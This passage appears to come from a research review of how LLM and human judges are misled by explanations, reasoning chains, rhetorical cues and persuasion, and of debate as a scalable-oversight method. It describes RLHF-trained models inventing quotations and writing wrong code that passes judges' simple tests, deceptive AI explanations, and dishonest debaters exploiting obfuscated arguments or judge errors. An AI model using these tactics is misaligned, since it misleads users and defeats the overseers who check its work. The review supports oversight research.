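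In the experiment, plain justifications and persuasive arguments each lowered the criterion by 0.39 on average, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 0.45. Average *d′* rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, which could easily be chance, so the judges mostly became more lenient. A moderate loss of ability is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in *d′* with plain justifications runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and the judges' *d′* started at only about 0.5 (calculated from their average rates).

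Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points from 58.3% because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate although its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

The averages also combine very different judges. When the eight open-source models saw explanations, their rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points. InternVL3.5-8B's rate fell from 41.7% to 10.4% with a plain justification. For four of the six proprietary models, the rate fell by 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter on wrong answers, but not necessarily because they were checking the explanations. Gemini became slightly stricter, by the same amount with real explanations as with filler. Luna's *d′* rose with both real explanations and filler, and explanations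 made it more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

Cai and colleagues set most of these judges to the lowest available reasoning level. Asking them to reason before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect.

### Long reasoning chains

The explanations in that experiment were one paragraph long. Reasoning models can produce pages of working, including doubts, recollections and second attempts, and a developer might hope that showing this to a judge would help it find mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten judges on general knowledge and mathematics questions, with and without the generator's reasoning.

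They classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges and the other seven as weak, based on their size and how well they answered factual questions. "Weak" here means weaker than those three judges, not necessarily weaker than the generator. The table shows rates calculated from the published results for three judges on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Judge | Source of answers and reasoning | Wrong answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning | Correct answers accepted: answer only → with reasoning |
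|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (weak) | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| GPT-4o (strong) | Qwen3-8B | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (strong) | Qwen3-8B | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |
| Qwen3-8B (weak) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| GPT-4o (strong) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (strong) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the presence of reasoning easily sways weak judges, while strong judges use it more selectively. The top half of the table fits this, but "selectively" may overstate how well Claude used the reasoning. Its agreement with the gold labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw Qwen's reasoning, mainly because it became stricter and more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. It also stopped accepting many correct answers, and its discrimination fell from 62 points to 48. DeepSeek-V3.1's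 discrimination on the same answers rose slightly, from 46 points to 52.

DeepSeek's reasoning misled the strong judges too. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers when it saw only the answer, and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. Its *d′* fell from about 2.5 to 0.7, which means it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when they lead to a wrong answer. That seems likely, but they didn't measure the quality of the chains. The answers were the same with and without reasoning, so the reasoning must have caused the change. But switching generators changes the answers as well as the reasoning, so it is hard to say which feature of the reasoning mattered.

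It is also unclear why GPT-4o lost so much ability here when the image judges lost little or none. The image judges may have had little ability to lose, since their *d′* was only about 0.5 from the start. It may also matter that they could still check the image, while a judge of a factual answer could check the generator's several paragraphs of supposed recollection only against its own memory. One of Tu and colleagues' examples asks who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The generator places the song on the wrong album, claims to recall a fan called Amanda Kessel who had a connection with the band, and checks this against further details that it has also made up. A judge without the correct answer, Lisa Stelly, will find nothing inconsistent in the story.

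The division into weak and strong judges only partly holds in mathematics. On 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to competition-style problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 83% of the wrong answers without reasoning and 87% with it. GPT-4o accepted only 1% and 9%. Among the weak judges, Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate rose from 34% to 87%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly, from 74% to 70%.

Tu and colleagues also put four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of each chain. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. The statements had a smaller effect when placed at the end. Making them false usually lowered acceptance further, though not for every judge, and adding more false statements didn't consistently lower it more.

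The true statements disrupt relevance rather than fluency, the paper's term, because each one is fluent on its own. The result therefore resembles the image judges' reaction to reasoning from another question. The result isn't a sign of careful checking, since 44.8% of the answers in this sample were correct and GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of those. The judges could also reply only "certain" or "uncertain", with no room to reason, so some of these verdicts may express doubt rather than a belief that the answer was wrong.

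### Rhetorical cues in mathematics solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested rhetoric that has nothing to do with the mathematics. They had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six collections, and people checked each one. They then added one of seven cues and asked 14 judges for a score from 0 to 5. The cues were:

- *Consistency*, a claim that the judge had supported this kind of reasoning before
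- *Majority*, for example "Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution"
- *Flattery* of the judge's expertise
- *Reciprocity*, an appeal to reward the effort that went into the solution
- *Pity* for the difficult circumstances behind it
- *Authority*, a claim that an expert had validated it
- *Identity*, a claim that a model that values logic would naturally agree

Hwang and colleagues report results in most detail for four judges, which gives 24 combinations of judge and problem collection. The reciprocity cue raised the average score in 23 of them and the consistency cue in 22, but the majority cue did so in only 11 and the pity cue in 7. The largest increase was from 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged American Mathematics Competitions problems with the consistency cue.

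Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that all the judges are vulnerable is misleading for GPT-4o, although some cue did raise each judge's score on at least one collection. The average score GPT-4o gave rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of cue and collection, and across all 42 the cues lowered it by about 0.7%. The majority cue lowered it on every collection, by up to 6.5%. The published average gains for each cue, such as 3.55% for consistency, count only the cases where the score rose, so they overstate the gain to expect from adding a cue.

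The cues had small effects compared with explanations. Ordinary explanations raised the image judges' average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 of the full scale. The largest increase from a single cue was 0.06 of the scale (0.31 points out of 5, from GPT-3.5 Turbo), and most were below 0.03. This comparison is rough because the judges and tasks differ. Every solution also contained worked reasoning before any cue was added, and Qwen 2.5 14B already gave the flawed solutions to problems from the MATH collection an average of 3.57 out of 5. This suggests that the judge was convinced mostly by the mathematics itself.

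Combining cues raised scores more than single cues did. With consistency and identity cues together, Qwen 2.5 14B's average score on SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems, rose from 3.02 to 3.34. But Hwang and colleagues used only flawed solutions in these scoring tests, so we can't tell whether the cues made judges less discriminating or would have raised scores for correct solutions just as much.

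In a pairwise test, Qwen 2.5 14B judged two solutions to each of 100 problems, with each pair shown in both orders. Without cues, solution A won 36% of comparisons, solution B won 41%, and 23% were ties. Adding the consistency cue to A raised its wins to 42%, while B's wins fell only to 40.5%. Most of A's gain therefore came from ties, which fell to 17.5%. The other successful cues followed a similar pattern. So a cue may decide a comparison that the judge finds close without often reversing a clear preference, though a shift of six points on 100 problems is small. The results also don't separate pairs by which solution was correct, so they don't show how often a cue made a wrong answer beat a correct one.

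### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tests that question more directly. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract popular but false answers. One debater explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. The other argued for a false answer as forcefully and emotionally as possible, under instructions to show no doubt and mention no opposing evidence. A judge saw both arguments in random order, chose one and rated its own confidence. The same model played all three roles in each debate, and the five models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

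All five models chose the falsehood in some cases, often with high confidence. Agarwal and Khanna's main measure divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong choices by its total confidence in all its choices. A judge that errs on 2 of 10 questions scores 20% if it is equally confident throughout, and more if it is more confident when it is wrong. Most models did best when each side had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers may have left out details the judge needed, and that longer ones may have given the emotional argument more room.

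The experiment can't show that rhetoric caused the errors, because only the false answer had a determined advocate. A fair test would also pair a forceful argument for the true answer with a neutral explanation of the false one, and include a baseline where both explanations are neutral. Without that baseline, we can't know how many of the false answers the judges would have chosen anyway. This is a serious problem because the judges are small models. One question asks for the "Real" football club with a white and black kit that helped found La Liga. The answer is Real Unión, and the advocate argues for Real Madrid. A 3-billion-parameter model that picks Real Madrid may never have learned about Real Unión. Much stronger judges are now available, so the error rates of these five are also a poor guide to current ones.

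### What the judge already believes

Judges' existing beliefs can matter more than how well someone argues. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were, from 1 to 7. Some were single sentences with no evidence. For example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" got a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers any reason to believe it.

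Every model showed the same tendency. The average gap between a harmful claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with it didn't solve the problem. Zahraei and colleagues wrote that a bare assertion that matched a model's training could outscore a well-crafted argument against it. They also examined the reasoning behind inflated scores. In 88% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the lack of evidence, but the model gave a high score anyway.

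Relying on prior knowledge is a fault in a judge of persuasiveness, but a judge of correctness should use what it knows. In another test, two debaters gave speeches with the same structure. On harmful claims, judges scored the one defending the truth 0.36 to 2.22 points higher, depending on the model. These judges would probably reject a wrong answer about bleach, even if it were well argued.

This protection comes from what the judge believes, though, whether or not it is true. Zahraei and colleagues showed this by inventing a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and training a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most dramatic examples, and the average shifts were between about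 1 and 1.7 points. Because Anvik doesn't exist, greater accuracy can't explain the change. A judge that has learned something false could resist a correct answer in the same way.

A weaker judge knows the answers to fewer of the questions it judges, so it gets less of this protection. Even knowing the answer doesn't always protect a judge. Cai and colleagues gave their judges deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges averaged 93.2% accuracy when they answered these questions themselves, but they rejected only 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 77% when there was a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly on its own, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 percentage points when the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations.

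## Do people follow truth or rhetoric when only one side argues?

Like model judges, people often can't check every step or fact in an answer. In the experiments below, people read a single advocate's argument or chatted with the advocate, and nobody argued the other side. Researchers who study debate between models call this setup *consultancy* and use it as a baseline.

### Training a model on human approval

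The usual starting point is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at a task or only better at looking right. RLHF is a standard way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, build an automatic reward that imitates the ratings, and train the model to earn that reward.

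The experiments used two tasks. In the first, from a collection called QuALITY, a 7-billion-parameter model got a question about a long passage, chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS collection, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for difficult algorithm problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

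Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward built from people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and once with a general reward built from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

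People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
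|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

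The approval and error rates also allow a rough estimate of how many correct and wrong outputs judges accepted. Approval includes all the outputs judges accept, wrong or correct, while the error rate includes the wrong ones they accept and the correct ones they reject. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, judges would have accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs per 100, in the order of the table. They would also have accepted about 5 fewer correct outputs per 100 in the first case and about the same number in the other two. So these judges became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, whereas most of Cai and colleagues' image judges simply became more lenient when they saw explanations.

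Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since the programming judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the case, so a few gullible people didn't produce the result. The evidence from programming is limited, though, because there were only ten judges and the increase in their error rate only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

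### How the wrong outputs changed

Before training, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers. It might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence supported its answer. For example, on a question about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds, and supported this with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The judge agreed, citing the statistics as a reason. In other arguments, the model selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, or included a faulty causal step in an otherwise coherent case.

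The wrong programs became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions, so judges relied more on running tests. Programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Some from the trained model passed all three to five of the judge's tests, which the model had never seen. For one problem, the trained model's wrong program passed the judge's tests and the untrained model's did not, even though the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

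The programming model had learned to pass the kind of simple tests the judges used. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models got better at the tasks and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an accidental product of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). During training on the reading task, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer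 correctly, and the reward models had no basis for scoring its answers on correctness.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward. With roughly the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. With the full passage, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

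In a reply published alongside the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said that such truncation is common in popular training software. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. That is reasonable to study, but withholding the passage removes any chance of noticing an invented quotation, which a judge who skims it still has. The original paper mentioned neither choice, so readers took the set-up to be more ordinary than it was.

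The critique doesn't refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the wrong answers that remained after the repaired training, about 28% of the total, would have been more convincing than before. A model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more misleading. They also retrained the model in only one of the three cases. On the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on that task.

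The finding that holds up best is that human judges accept more wrong answers when training rewards plausibility and can't detect errors. How often ordinary training meets that condition is much less certain. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives partial support from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the evaluators' top rating, but on one of its three benchmarks the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results measure misleading language and don't show how often anyone accepted a wrong answer.

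### Arguing for right and wrong quiz answers

An experiment can also assign the advocate an answer to defend, without training it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, some chatted with another person, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker followed them.

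| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right option | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered accuracy more when it argued for a wrong one.

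People followed Claude 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates their preference for truth, because most of them would have chosen the right answer anyway. It is fairer to measure how far Claude moved them from the 70.2% baseline, using the same *z* conversion as in signal detection theory, because a few points near 100% take more persuasion than a few points near 50%. On that scale, Claude moved people 0.40 standard deviations towards the right answer when it argued for it, and 0.40 away when it argued against it. Human persuaders moved them 0.24 towards it and 0.21 away. These are rough calculations from group averages, but they suggest that the arguments were about equally strong whether or not they were true, and that people resisted wrong answers mainly because of what they already knew.

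In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the gain and loss in accuracy were less evenly matched. Accuracy was 75.3% without a persuader, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer (0.29 standard deviations higher) and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one (0.49 lower). The follow-up replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories, so it isn't an exact repeat.

The quiz takers became warier. Claude's success rate fell by about 1.6 points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but didn't clearly fall when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues also looked at cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Overall compliance fell from 72.6% before such a case to 60.5% after it. There was no similar drop with human persuaders. Catching a model in one error may therefore make people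 doubt its other arguments, even the true ones. But the study didn't assign people to catch errors, so some of the drop may only reflect who caught them and when in the quiz they did.

### Honest and deceptive explanations

Quiz takers could argue with Claude, but people often get only a verdict and a sentence of explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true" and could change each rating after seeing feedback from an AI system. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw a reason from GPT-3, a much older model. About half the feedback was deceptive.

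Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. They also raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than deceptive verdicts without reasons did. The honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ detectably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so style is unlikely to explain why the deceptive ones had more effect. Honest feedback may simply have changed beliefs less because it more often agreed with what people already thought.

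People found deceptive explanations less credible when the stated reason, even if true, didn't support the verdict. Model judges reacted similarly to reasoning taken from another question. But this sensitivity to logic protects people only against invalid arguments, because a false verdict can follow logically from a false premise. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking didn't reliably protect them either.

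The gold labels in this study need some caution because at least one is wrong. Danry and colleagues list the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true in their published trivia examples, but flight recorders are orange. The "honest" explanation describes matte black paint, and the "deceptive" one describes bright orange paint that makes the box easier to find after a crash, so anyone who believed the deceptive explanation was right. One bad label can't account for the results on headlines, but it makes the comparison between honest and deceptive trivia explanations less secure.

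### Persuasion without a right answer

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. Attitude change and donations measure persuasion, but not whether people chose a wrong answer over a right one, because there is no gold label for whether someone should support a policy or give to a charity. These studies are still relevant because the researchers checked the persuaders' factual claims.

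Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically made the claims less accurate. The methods worked by getting models to use more information, which suggests that accuracy fell as models included more factual claims.

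Comparisons between language models and human persuaders have given mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, across 18,978 conversations. On ten British policy questions, the models shifted attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when people answered again five to ten months later, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about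 four and a half months.

The models' lead seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only the accurate claims lowered that figure to 75%.

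People barely noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so they did little to reward accuracy. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive model need not be inaccurate.

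The results on confident language differ between the two lines of work. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" statistically explained part of Claude's advantage in the quiz. In the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still outperformed them. A confident tone may matter more when a message is short and the question has a definite answer, but neither study tested this by changing only the tone.

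### What would change if judges could check?

In most of these experiments, people had little time, unfamiliar material and no good way to look things up. None of the studies compared people who had better and worse means of checking, so one can only estimate from the details which results would hold if people could check claims more easily.

The effect in the reading results would probably be much smaller if judges had more time or could search the text. A 5,000-token passage is around 3,700 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read, but Wen and colleagues gave their judges three minutes. The questions were answerable, since the correct answers came from people who read the same passages without a time limit. A judge who could search the text would see in seconds that an invented quotation wasn't there. A subtle causal fallacy would be harder to catch by searching.

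The programming result looks more durable because those judges could already test the programs, and did. More time would help only if they spent it on harder tests, because more tests as simple as the first few would mostly make them more confident in a wrong program.

Liu and colleagues banned web searches, which would settle most trivia questions whatever the persuader argued, but not forecasts. In the political experiments, checking could remove the false claims, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a model that made only accurate claims might be almost as persuasive.

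People also have to decide to check. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that people examined arguments more critically when they knew or suspected that AI was involved, and Liu and colleagues' quiz takers grew more sceptical after resisting a wrong answer. But people who are suspicious of a source still don't know which of its claims is false. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, about one every 23 seconds, and someone with time to look up three would have had little idea which to choose.

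## Does an opposing debater help a weaker judge find the truth?

An opponent who knows the subject could show a judge which of an advocate's claims to check. This is the idea behind *debate*, in which two models argue against each other before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

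### Why lying might be harder

A liar has to defend every step of an argument, while the opponent only has to find one false step. The judge also has less to check. In the picture-counting example, if an opponent said that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, not 31, the judge could check that one sum instead of the whole solution.

In a longer argument, the opponent can dispute one step, the other debater can break that step into smaller ones, and the opponent can then dispute one of those. They repeat this until the disputed step is simple enough for the judge to evaluate. If each exchange narrows the dispute to a tenth of its previous size, three exchanges narrow a dispute over 1,000 steps to one step.

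Irving and colleagues made this precise using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge with limited time who checks answers alone can handle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins generalised versions of many board games. A full proof that one player wins has to cover every reply the opponent could make, but in a debate the debaters play out only one sequence of moves.

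They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of the digits without debate and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels.

Perfect play is a strong assumption. In a real debate, the honest side has to find the false step, and the judge has to recognise the problem when someone points it out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, also point out that most experiments treat lying as defending the wrong answer. But a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one.

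The researchers first recorded which position each of four models consistently took on 145 moral and opinion questions with no agreed answer, then had the models debate them. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own positions. This supports part of the hypothesis, but the advantage went to the debater that believed its case, and that debater may not have the correct answer. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own position as higher in quality.

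### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a more basic problem, *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and claims that there is no divisor in the first range, none in the second, and so on. The opponent can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the million claims is false, but not which. If it has to pick one to examine more closely, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

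In this example the judge could run the test too, but many subjects have no such quick check. The judge also cannot take the opponent's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat any long, sound argument by making the same claim.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answer this objection with a different protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They argue about that claim in the same way until they reach one the judge can check.

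The estimator no longer needs to find the flaw. In the prime-number example, it can give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999%. These small doubts add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The prover can't show that any single estimate is far wrong unless it knows which range contains a divisor.

The same tactic could also defeat a correct argument that needs a million steps. The proof therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that the correct answer has an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument from several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long argument that depends on every step being right may not be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's.

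It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. The guarantee also requires a judge who is right about the small claims at the end, and training that finds the winning strategies. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. The experiments below use simpler debates, so they don't test the prover–estimator protocol.

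### Hidden and visible evidence in the 2024 experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early success. Two models read a long passage and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the passage and learned about it only from the debaters. Without the passage or any help, model judges were 48% accurate and human judges 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

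Part of that gain may have come from the judge learning what the passage said. Debaters who quote a text the judge can't see can inform the judge even if neither side refutes anything.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and images, as well as on passages hidden from the judge. On most tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with having the judge answer the question directly, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the source text and gave mixed results when it could see everything.

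Assigning answers at random makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time, even if it knows the right one. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model, the *proposer*, wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as the *critic*, decided whether it agreed and argued for its own view. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles.

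They measured the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. For either kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × right verdicts / (2 × right verdicts + false acceptances + false rejections)

where "right verdicts" counts only that kind. In the invented example with 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, the judge accepted 57 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. Its F1 is 114 / (114 + 18 + 3) = 0.84 for correct answers and 44 / (44 + 18 + 3) = 0.68 for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.76. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would be right about 60 of them, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.375 because its F1 for wrong answers would be zero.

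| Debating model → judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
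| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, chiefly because the judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that the false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in those pairings, while the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. A critic can offer an input on which a program fails. For the faulty median program, for example, a critic could suggest 1, 2, 3, 4. The judge then only has to trace the program on that input, rather than find the input first.

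Claude Opus 4.5 behaved differently from the other two successful judges. When it saw only the answer, it tended to reject too many answers. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct answers by 33.3 percentage points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong ones by 8.5 points. The same change cut the Qwen3.5-35B judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points and barely affected its acceptance of correct ones.

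The critic helped only when it classified answers better than the judge did from the answer alone, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was less than a point better than the judge, if at all. The judge also checked less for itself once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony. The figures for checking come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, so they don't show how often judges checked before reaching a wrong one.

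Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, but only some pairings succeeded. Success seems to depend on whether the critic knows something the judge doesn't. However, the two conditions held or failed together every time, and the successful pairings also used the most capable models, so five pairings can't show which condition is responsible.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted a better classifier's verdicts, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly with similar results. Debate is most valuable if the judge can also resist a mistaken or dishonest critic. This experiment provides little evidence about whether it can, because nobody had trained the critic to win.

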